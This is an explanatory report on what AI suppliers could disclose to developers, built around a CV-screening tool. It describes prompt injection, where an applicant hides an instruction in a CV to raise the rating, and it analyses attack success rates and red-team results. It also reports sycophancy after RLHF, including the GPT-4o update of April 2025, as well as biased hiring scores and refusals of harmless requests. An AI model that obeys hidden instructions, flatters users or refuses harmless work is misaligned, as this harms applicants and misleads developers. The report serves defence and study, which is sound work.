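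| Long inputs | Very long inputs may affect quality. | The model missed a fact we asked for in 3% of documents under 10 pages and 11% of those over 40 pages (500 of each; margins 1.5 and 2.7 points). |
| Consistency | Outputs may differ between requests. | We asked the model to rate each of 800 texts out of 100, five times. For one text in eight, the ratings differed by more than 10 points. |
| Gaps in testing | (Nothing) | We did not test scanned documents, two-column layouts or judgements about people. |

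The statements in the empty column are true of every language model, so they can't help anyone choose between models or decide which checks to add. The statements in the useful column would also need the model version, the settings and the full instructions, which the supplier could give once at the top.

### If the supplier can't foresee the use

The evidence on benchmarks supports suppliers' objection that they can't test a model for thousands of different customers. If good results on one task don't carry over to another, a supplier can't promise that a model that summarises reports well will also rank CVs well. If a change of instructions can help one deployment and harm another, the supplier can't fully predict the effects of instructions it hasn't seen.

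The supplier in the table reported the conditions under which its model fails, such as missing information, German text and long documents, and it didn't have to think of recruitment to do so. These conditions occur in many applications, and there are far fewer of them than there are uses. The supplier also doesn't need to claim that its error rates will hold elsewhere. A 9% error rate on German documents gives the screening firm a reason to test German CVs, even if the firm then finds a different rate.

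The last row matters because the supplier will not have found every failure. A supplier may also worry that disclosing failures will make it look worse than a rival that discloses none. That concern justifies giving developers the details in confidence, but not withholding them.

The screening firm would still have to test its own tool. With the useful statement, it would start with long German CVs that leave out dates, and it would score each applicant several times before showing a recruiter the ranking.

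## Sharing red-team results

A limitations statement covers the mistakes a model makes by accident, but an applicant can also cause one on purpose, for example by hiding an instruction in a CV to rate the candidate highly. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The CV-screening firm has more to fear from this than from most other attacks, because its tool reads documents written by strangers who all want a high score.

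Suppliers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming. How much the results help a developer depends on how much of the exercise the supplier shares.

### What a red-team exercise records

The table shows an invented record from a supplier that tested its model on business documents.

| Part of the record | Example entry | What the screening firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Instructions hidden in documents that the model summarises or rates. 60 scenarios. We did not test spreadsheets. | The test resembles its own use |
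| Testers and their access | 12 outside specialists, who could see the model's instructions and answers. Our filters were off. | Applicants know less than these testers, so they will probably succeed less often |
| Attempts | 50 per scenario, 3,000 in all | How hard the testers tried |
| Successes by type of harm | 45 (1.5%), in 14 scenarios. 30 changed a summary or rating, 12 revealed text from another document and 3 sent a message. | Most successes were of the kind an applicant would want |
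| Severity | High for revealed text and messages, medium for ratings | How the supplier ranks the harms |
| Fixes | Further training. The same testers then made 3,000 new attempts, and 18 succeeded (0.6%), in 7 scenarios. | The fix helped but did not end the problem |
| Still open | Instructions in scanned pages changed a rating in 5 scenarios | It should send scanned CVs to a person |

The supplier graded changed ratings as medium severity because it assumed somebody would check them. The firm would grade them as high because ratings are its whole product, so it needs the successful attacks broken down by type of harm as well as the supplier's severity grades.

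The retest used new attempts because a model can learn to resist the attacks it has already encountered and still remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* describes a cycle of this kind, in which the company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6 to withstand them.

Some red-team findings are useful without numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers often want only to show that a failure is possible, and that one unexpected example can be valuable. A supplier needs numbers when it claims that its model is safer than another, or safer than it used to be.

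### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the model to do what it should not. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100. In 392 tries, the number used in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the chance is 98%.

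Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how much this matters by comparing the formula with measured results from several published tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

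| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set of attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

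The formula overestimates every time, most likely because the rate per attempt is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of attempts in half of a supplier's scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, an attacker would succeed in only about 43% of them. A developer should therefore treat the formula as a warning and ask for the measured rate at several numbers of attempts, and for the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

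The screening firm faces many attackers who each get one try, so its arithmetic is simpler. If 200 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs and 0.5% of these attempts succeed, the firm should expect about one success a year, whether or not the attempts are independent. But successful attempts tend to spread. Anthropic warns that one hostile text on a public page can compromise every agent that reads it, and an applicant who finds a sentence that works can post it online for others to copy.

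The same data can also produce very different success rates, depending on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The paper reports a success rate of 3.2%, which is successes divided by all attempts. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

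Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research. One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack counted as successful on a request if any of 392 answers was harmful, but the rival was judged on only one answer per request.

They also warn that errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can distort comparisons. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge counts too many successes for one system and too few for the other. Two suppliers' rates are comparable only if the attacks, number of tries, settings and way of counting match, and if the judge is equally likely to miss a success, and equally likely to count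 a failure as a success, for both.

### What the published results show

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several suppliers. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the model take a harmful action and show no sign of it in the final answer.

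Every model failed on some attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini failed in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). One group of successful attacks used ordinary material such as job applications as cover, and worked on nine models.

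The competition was only partly independent, since suppliers helped sponsor and design it and some of their staff co-wrote the paper about it. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not favour one company. They could see the whole conversation before attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

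Anthropic has published the most useful breakdown of any supplier. Its Opus 5 card gives the share of attacks that succeeded in three settings, with and without additional safeguards that inspect incoming material and sometimes block risky actions. The results are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
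|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 200 | 0.18% | 2.09% | 0.09% | 0.41% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 0.25% | 5.11% | 1.46% | 0.46% |
| Browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

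Which model or configuration resists attacks best can depend on where it is used. Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in computer use, but in the browser it failed about 30 times as often. Extended thinking reduced Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A developer who knew only a model's average failure rate could easily choose the wrong model or configuration.

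The browser results also show why developers need to know which safeguards were on. Anthropic tested the browser agent inside Claude Cowork, one of its own products, with safeguards that it offers in such products. The screening firm calls the model through the API and can't assume it gets the same protection, so the 3.70% may be closer to its situation than the zero. Even with a measured rate of zero, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all possible browser scenarios, if the 129 tested were a random sample of them.

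Anthropic also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and says it had not yet set up the live programme that rewards outsiders for attacking its newest model. It notes that its comparison with rivals is uneven, because it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have safeguards. In that comparison, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose the benchmark and ran the comparison, so a careful buyer would want someone else to repeat it.

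OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that the model resisted. For prompt injection through outside material, that share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so a new attacker might succeed more often.

The type of attack matters just as much. OpenAI also tests direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed about 0.05% of these, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. Applicants never type into the screening tool, so the firm needs the indirect figure, which is about 75 times higher. A supplier that advertised only the direct figure would badly mislead the firm,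 even though the figure is accurate.

Suppliers also publish results from testing their models against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden help. OpenAI, for instance, says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. These results matter to the public and to regulators, but the screening firm can learn almost nothing from them about how the model handles CVs.

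Other suppliers are less consistent. VentureBeat observed that the card for Opus 4.8 broke red-team results down by setting, while other suppliers' cards did not. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that only some of the 13 companies they scored let outsiders evaluate models before release.

### Why the rates may not hold for a CV tool

Most of these tests count harmful actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money. The screening tool can't do any of these because it returns only a summary and a score, so in one respect the firm is safer than the tests suggest. But the failure the firm cares about is a hidden instruction that raises a score, say from 61 to 78, and most of the tests would not have counted that as a successful attack.

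Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the firm's instructions, the layout of its CVs, how its software extracts their text and which tools it connects. If the firm later lets the model email candidates or look up their past applications, a hidden instruction could do much more damage, even though the model and its published rate would not have changed. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material away from the parts of the system that decide its actions, which only the developer can do for its own product.

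*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) concludes that testers must repeat red teaming, especially after a structural change to the application. The supplier can't do this for every product, but it can tell developers which kinds of documents and instructions to try first.

### Does sharing results help attackers?

Suppliers' main objection to disclosure, which Google raised with the EU's negotiators in 2023, is that attackers read it too.

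Software companies have faced the same problem for decades. Usually, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. The maker then publishes a notice listing the affected versions, the severity and the remedy, generally without code for carrying out the attack.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows the difference between announcing a flaw and publishing code that exploits it. In March, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, with a bulletin that rated the flaw critical. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published code that exploited it. In May, criminals used that code in a worm that spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Microsoft's bulletin had given owners two months to protect themselves. Notices also carry some risk, since skilled attackers can study a fix to work out what it repairs.

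The comparison is weaker support for sharing than it first appears, because a model's weaknesses rarely have a clean fix. A supplier can make an attack less likely to succeed by retraining the model or adding filters, but it can seldom rule the attack out. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A supplier that disclosed nothing until it had a complete fix would therefore wait indefinitely.

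An attack that works on one company's model can also work on another's. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. A supplier that published its full findings could therefore expose its competitors' customers, who had no say in the decision to publish.

Both differences are good reasons to keep the wording of attacks secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold rates or general categories. Attackers who learn that browser agents fail more often than coding agents know which to target, but they still have to find an attack that works. Developers who learn the same thing can remove the browser, add a check or choose another model. Suppliers that offer a model through an API also have an advantage over software makers, because they can update it for every customer at once. A supplier that publishes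 its weights can't, so it has more reason to be cautious about disclosing an unfixed weakness.

### Four levels of disclosure

A supplier doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Level | Who receives it | What it contains | What the screening firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method only | Everyone | Who tested, for how long, with what access, and which harms they looked for | See whether anyone tested documents from strangers |
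| Aggregate rates | Everyone | Success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, with the scenarios that failed | Compare versions and settings, with the cautions above |
| Categories of open weakness | Developers, in confidence | Kinds of input that still cause failures, how often and how badly | Test those inputs first and add checks |
| Full findings | Regulators and public safety institutes | Successful attacks word for word, transcripts and internal severity ratings | Nothing directly, but an official can check the supplier's claims |

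Dziemian and colleagues used a similar scale for the competition. Each supplier received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American institutes received everything. Nobody prepared a version for developers, and the public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model.

The EU's Code of Practice has much the same gap. Its Safety and Security chapter lets the AI Office get roughly the fourth level for models with systemic risk. But any public summary need only cover systemic risks, and an applicant cheating a hiring tool is unlikely to count as one.

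Some suppliers publish more than the Code calls for. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months that covers its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models. But the report is about catastrophic risks, so it is of little use to a company that sells recruitment software.

A developer can still ask for the third level, since the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) lets it request further information from suppliers that have signed. A known weakness to hidden instructions is relevant to software that reads CVs. The supplier may protect its trade secrets, but a sentence such as "instructions in scanned pages still change ratings" is hardly a trade secret and contains nothing an attacker could copy.

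Suppliers could also let developers benefit from the full findings without disclosing them. Dziemian and colleagues keep most of their successful attacks private but offer to run the full set against a system on request. A supplier could do the same for the screening firm's tool by inserting its attacks into 500 test CVs and reporting how many scores rose. The firm would learn how vulnerable its product is without seeing the wording of any attack.

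## Documenting reinforcement learning from human feedback

When testers find that hidden instructions can change a model's answers, the supplier usually responds with more post-training. Post-training also shapes how the model handles ordinary requests, including how freely it praises, when it refuses, and whether it corrects a user who is wrong. These behaviors will affect the CV-screening firm's scores. The best-known way to train them into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

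### How RLHF works

The supplier starts with a pre-trained model and usually fine-tunes it first on sample answers written by people or other models. RLHF then has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people, called raters, choose the better ones.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score, *r*.
3. The supplier trains the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

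Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly. With a one-point gap, it predicts that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a three-point gap, 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding a constant to every score for one request would change none of the predictions, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Developers therefore learn nothing from a supplier's report that the average reward is 7.2.

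*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the third step in its ideal form. The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × r), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard the supplier pushes for high scores.

Suppose a recruiter tells the screening tool that a weak applicant looks perfect and asks whether it agrees. Before RLHF, the model agrees 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward model scores it one point higher. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time with β = 1, 83% with β = 3 and 97% with β = 5, where a higher β means training favours high-scoring answers more strongly. A mild preference among raters can thus become a nearly fixed habit in the model. Engineers call this over-optimisation, or pushing too hard towards an imperfect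 score. Real training only approximates the formula, but it also makes the model agree more often.

Suppliers now also use feedback from sources other than human raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person compares the answers. Some suppliers also train their models on written rules of behaviour. OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Documentation that covers only the human raters would therefore leave out much of what shapes a current model.

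### How the supplier's choices reach the screening tool

A reward model learns its raters' tastes, so the choice of raters matters. Raters unfamiliar with the German training system, for instance, may favour summaries that treat an *Ausbildung* as less than a degree. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that models trained only on the choices of a representative panel, drawn by lot, matched the values of a representative US public better than models trained on everyone's choices. The result is suggestive, since the experiment used one collection of human preferences, one family of models and an automated judge. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Yet outsiders know little about who rated the answers in most reward datasets,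 according to *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language.

Raters also follow instructions, and if these favour complete and confident answers, the model may learn to add a degree that the CV doesn't mention. Whether raters judge answers to their own questions may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater who shares the mistake in a question will prefer an answer that repeats it, so models trained on such ratings should flatter more. They did not test this.

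Refusals receive scores in training like any other answer. If the supplier rewards the model for refusing requests that touch on mental health, the model may decline to summarise the CV of a nurse who worked on a psychiatric ward, and she could drop out of the ranking of applicants without being scored. If the supplier rewards refusals too little, the model may follow an employer's instruction to mark down women with young children.

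The last choice is how strongly to optimise for the reward model's score. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger sets, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The researchers told the model whether to agree, so its spontaneous replies might score differently. Suppliers' private reward models may also be better.

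A supplier can't tell which way training will push a model just by knowing which kind of answer most raters prefer. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In nine pairs out of ten, raters choose agreement 60% of the time, but in the tenth they choose it 1% of the time. Overall, they prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But if the reward model's scores match the log-odds of these preferences, agreement scores 0.4 points higher in each of the nine pairs and 4.6 points lower in the tenth, so correction gets the higher average score. A supplier that wants to warn developers about flattery should measure it in the finished model.

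### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice.

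The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

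The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

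By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account in May attributed the sycophancy to several changes and called this an early assessment. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and neither gives the weights of the reward signals or measures how much more the new version flattered users than the old one.

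OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if users liked the model. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain the known limitations of incremental ones. But OpenAI made this promise about "the models in ChatGPT", and the screening firm uses the API.

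A notice that OpenAI had begun training on users' ratings would have given developers a reason to check whether the new version gave weak work higher marks than the old one. Better disclosure of known flaws would not have helped before the release, because OpenAI had not measured this flaw.

### Published rules of behaviour

Two large suppliers, one of them Anthropic, publish the rules they want their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models' values and behaviour. The document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution relies mostly on principles but includes a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

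*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI keeps revising it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI has also released the Model Spec into the public domain and published prompts that it used to test whether models follow the rules. The screening firm could adapt these for its own tests.

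Anthropic says that publishing its constitution lets people understand which behaviours are "intended versus unintended". Developers can use this distinction to decide how to respond to unwanted behaviour. If the screening tool breaks the supplier's rules by praising a weak applicant, the firm can report a fault and expect a correction. If the tool refuses to judge an applicant's health because the rules require it, the firm should redesign its request.

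Rules describe only how the supplier wants the model to behave. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered its users even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. To rely on a rule, a developer also needs to know how often the model breaks it.

### What post-training does in hiring tests

Researchers have recently begun to trace biased hiring decisions to particular stages of training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten open models before and after post-training. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants for each of 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. Each model received 121,600 requests.

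Post-training made the models better at choosing qualified applicants, but it also lowered the callback rate of older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants, and one of them, IBM's Granite 4, went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. In Google's Gemma 3, however, post-training almost removed a gap of about 7 points against Black applicants.

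Bone and colleagues could examine the intermediate stages of only one of the models, Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers before RLHF. A supplier that documented only its raters and reward model would have missed the cause.

Comparing a model with its base version, the model before any post-training, requires care. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three base models chose the first option listed in at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Bone and colleagues cancel out this tendency by putting each applicant first half the time. But a model that always picked the first applicant would then look perfectly fair, so some of the apparent damage from post-training could come from models starting to respond to the CVs. This can't be the whole explanation,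 because the base models did respond to qualifications to some extent.

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, provide the clearest evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because they controlled the starting point. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 conversations that never referred to a person, then trained it with a standard reward model. The model became more helpful, but its decisions differed more by race and gender, and three other language models rated its written answers as less even-handed.

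Part of the cause lay in the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the request described a white or male person. The standard method also compares answers only within one request, so it does not penalise a model for treating two requests differently when only the person's sex has changed. The researchers tried four remedies. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none brought it back to its original level. One remedy did well on tests with fixed choices and much worse on free text, so the screening firm should check the tool's summaries for bias as well as its scores. The experiment covered one small model and one reward model, and larger systems may behave differently.

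A new version can also reverse a bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of CVs identical except for the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with typically white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models did so significantly, and most favoured applicants with typically Black names, by up to 3 points. The researchers think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they didn't test this, and they had only one model from 2023. Whatever the cause, a firm that adjusted its tool to offset the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo could have made the bias in a later model worse.

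Models may also score candidates too generously. When nine models acted as HR managers in *You Are Rejected!* (2025), none rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two strongly recommended everybody. This pattern resembles flattery, but the study did not trace it to post-training. With such a model, the firm would see a shortlist in which every applicant scores above 80.

### What a supplier should disclose

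In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) proposed a disclosure list for RLHF. They asked companies to document the human feedback, the reward model, the trained model, and the audits and monitoring around it. They intended the list for the public and auditors and did not specify what developers should receive. The European AI Forum, however, wanted closed suppliers to tell developers about the raters. Research since then supports several additions to the list.

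The table sorts the items by whether a developer who knew the answer could do anything differently.

| Item | Draws on | Who can act on it | What the screening firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier chose and trained raters, and the countries and languages they came from | Casper and colleagues | Developer | Test the languages and groups that the raters did not represent |
| What the raters' instructions said about refusals, tone and judging people | Casper and colleagues | Developer | Look for invented details, inflated praise and refusals |
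| Which requests the raters saw | Casper and colleagues | Developer | See whether they included judgements about people |
| Kinds of feedback, and any new reward signal | Casper and colleagues; OpenAI | Developer | Rerun its tests when a signal changes |
| How often raters agreed, and checks on their work | Casper and colleagues | Auditor | Nothing |
| The formula for fitting the reward model, and how it treats disagreement | Casper and colleagues | Auditor | Nothing |
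| Whether the reward model scores the same answer differently when a person's race or sex changes | Demir and colleagues | Auditor | Nothing directly, as it uses only the finished model |
| Paired tests of the finished model by age, sex and race, with results before and after each stage | Bone and colleagues | Developer | Remove graduation years, or choose another model |
| How often the model agrees with a user's mistake | Shapira and colleagues | Developer | Keep recruiters' opinions out of the request |
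| The rules of behaviour in force, with their date | Anthropic; OpenAI | Developer | Separate faults from intended behaviour |
| Whether different suppliers' models share the same biases | Bone and colleagues | Regulator | Nothing, as it sees only its own tool |

The last row describes a danger that no firm could find by auditing itself. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would have called that applicant back less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training, mostly because the post-trained models agreed more about qualifications. With the post-trained models, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The researchers want regulators to run standard audits that compare the biases of different firms' tools.

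### Regulators only, or developers too?

The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form reserves the description of the training process for the authorities. Suppliers have good arguments for keeping it that way, since finding the right mix of reward signals takes expensive experiments and some developers compete with their suppliers. Casper and colleagues accepted that some details could help others copy a capability or misuse it, and suggested disclosing those details privately to auditors.

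Suppliers can also argue that the information is of little use, since the screening firm can't change the reward model but can test the finished model. Gao and colleagues found their gaps through ordinary APIs, without the suppliers' help. Knowing that an age gap came from supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF would probably not change what the firm does about it.

These arguments justify withholding the method, but they are weak grounds for withholding results. Small biases take many tests to detect, and Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs of CVs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions for the two applicants in only 5.8% of pairs. A firm that tried 200 pairs would expect about 12 such cases, with perhaps eight favouring the white applicant and four the Black applicant. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost 40% of the time. A supplier can run a test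 as large as Gao and colleagues' once for all its customers.

A developer also tests only for problems it has thought of. Even OpenAI, which has far more staff and data than the screening firm, had no release test for flattery in April 2025. A supplier can tell developers which habits its training tends to produce, without disclosing its reward weights, so that each developer doesn't have to discover those habits separately.

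The raters' instructions are harder to disclose because they can show competitors how a supplier defines a good answer. The firm needs only the passages on judging people and on refusals, which the supplier could summarise in confidence.

An invented entry shows how little a developer needs:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | 1,200 people in 14 countries, 70% of them working in English. None rated hiring decisions. |
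| Instructions | Prefer a candid answer to an encouraging one. Don't reward refusals of harmless requests about health. |
| Age | In 5,000 paired tests, the model rated people over 45 lower than younger people by 2.1 points out of 100 (margin 0.6). Before post-training, the gap was 0.4 points. |
| Agreement | When the user stated a wrong opinion, the model agreed in 12% of 2,000 cases. |
| Changes | Since May we have also trained on users' ratings. We have not tested whether this affects scores for people. |

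The screening firm could act on every line. It would test German CVs, hide graduation years, and remove recruiters' comments before asking the model for a score. It would also compare the scores from before and after May, because the supplier has admitted that it did not make that comparison.

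## Describing safety measures and what is left to the developer

Large suppliers train their models to refuse some requests, and they also filter and monitor use. Developers add their own safeguards. A developer can't decide what to add until it knows which of the supplier's safeguards apply to its product. That depends on how the developer gets the model.

### Where each safeguard sits

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they go wherever the weights go. Other safeguards run on the supplier's servers. Anthropic, for instance, uses two stages to filter hacking requests to Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a classifier. The classifier, a separate language model trained for the purpose, helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI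 also uses monitors that can stop an agent mid-task and offline detection that looks for abuse afterward.

The remaining safeguards belong in the application. Only the screening firm can decide which tools the model may use, when a recruiter steps in, and what the software records. The table shows which safeguards a developer gets by each route. The reseller column is based on the documentation for Claude.

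| Safeguard | Supplier's API | Cloud reseller | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, though fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Safety instructions from the supplier's own chat product | No | No | No |
| Filters that block requests | Yes | Yes, on Amazon Bedrock | Only if the developer runs its own |
| Automatic retry of blocked requests on another model | Yes, if the developer switches it on | On one Google Cloud version; elsewhere the developer sets it up | No |
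| Monitoring for abuse | By the supplier | On Bedrock, by Amazon | No |
| Later tightening by the supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permissions, human review, logging | Developer's job | Developer's job | Developer's job |

Resellers can add their own conditions. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for the Bedrock service, customers must opt in to Amazon's own review of data before they can use the model. The screening firm needs to know this before it signs up, because it would be sending applicants' personal data.

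### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. The same is true of the 5.2 versions. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved customers, according to its *Migration guide*.

The filters change what the product can do. With safeguards off, Mythos wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts, in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. Fable performs almost exactly like the older Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because on most interfaces the filters send flagged requests to that model.

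Anthropic's system card sometimes uses product names as labels for test configurations. Where its chapter on harmful requests distinguishes between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, "Mythos 5.1" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the chat service. A firm that calls Fable through the API may therefore need the figures labeled "Mythos 5.1".

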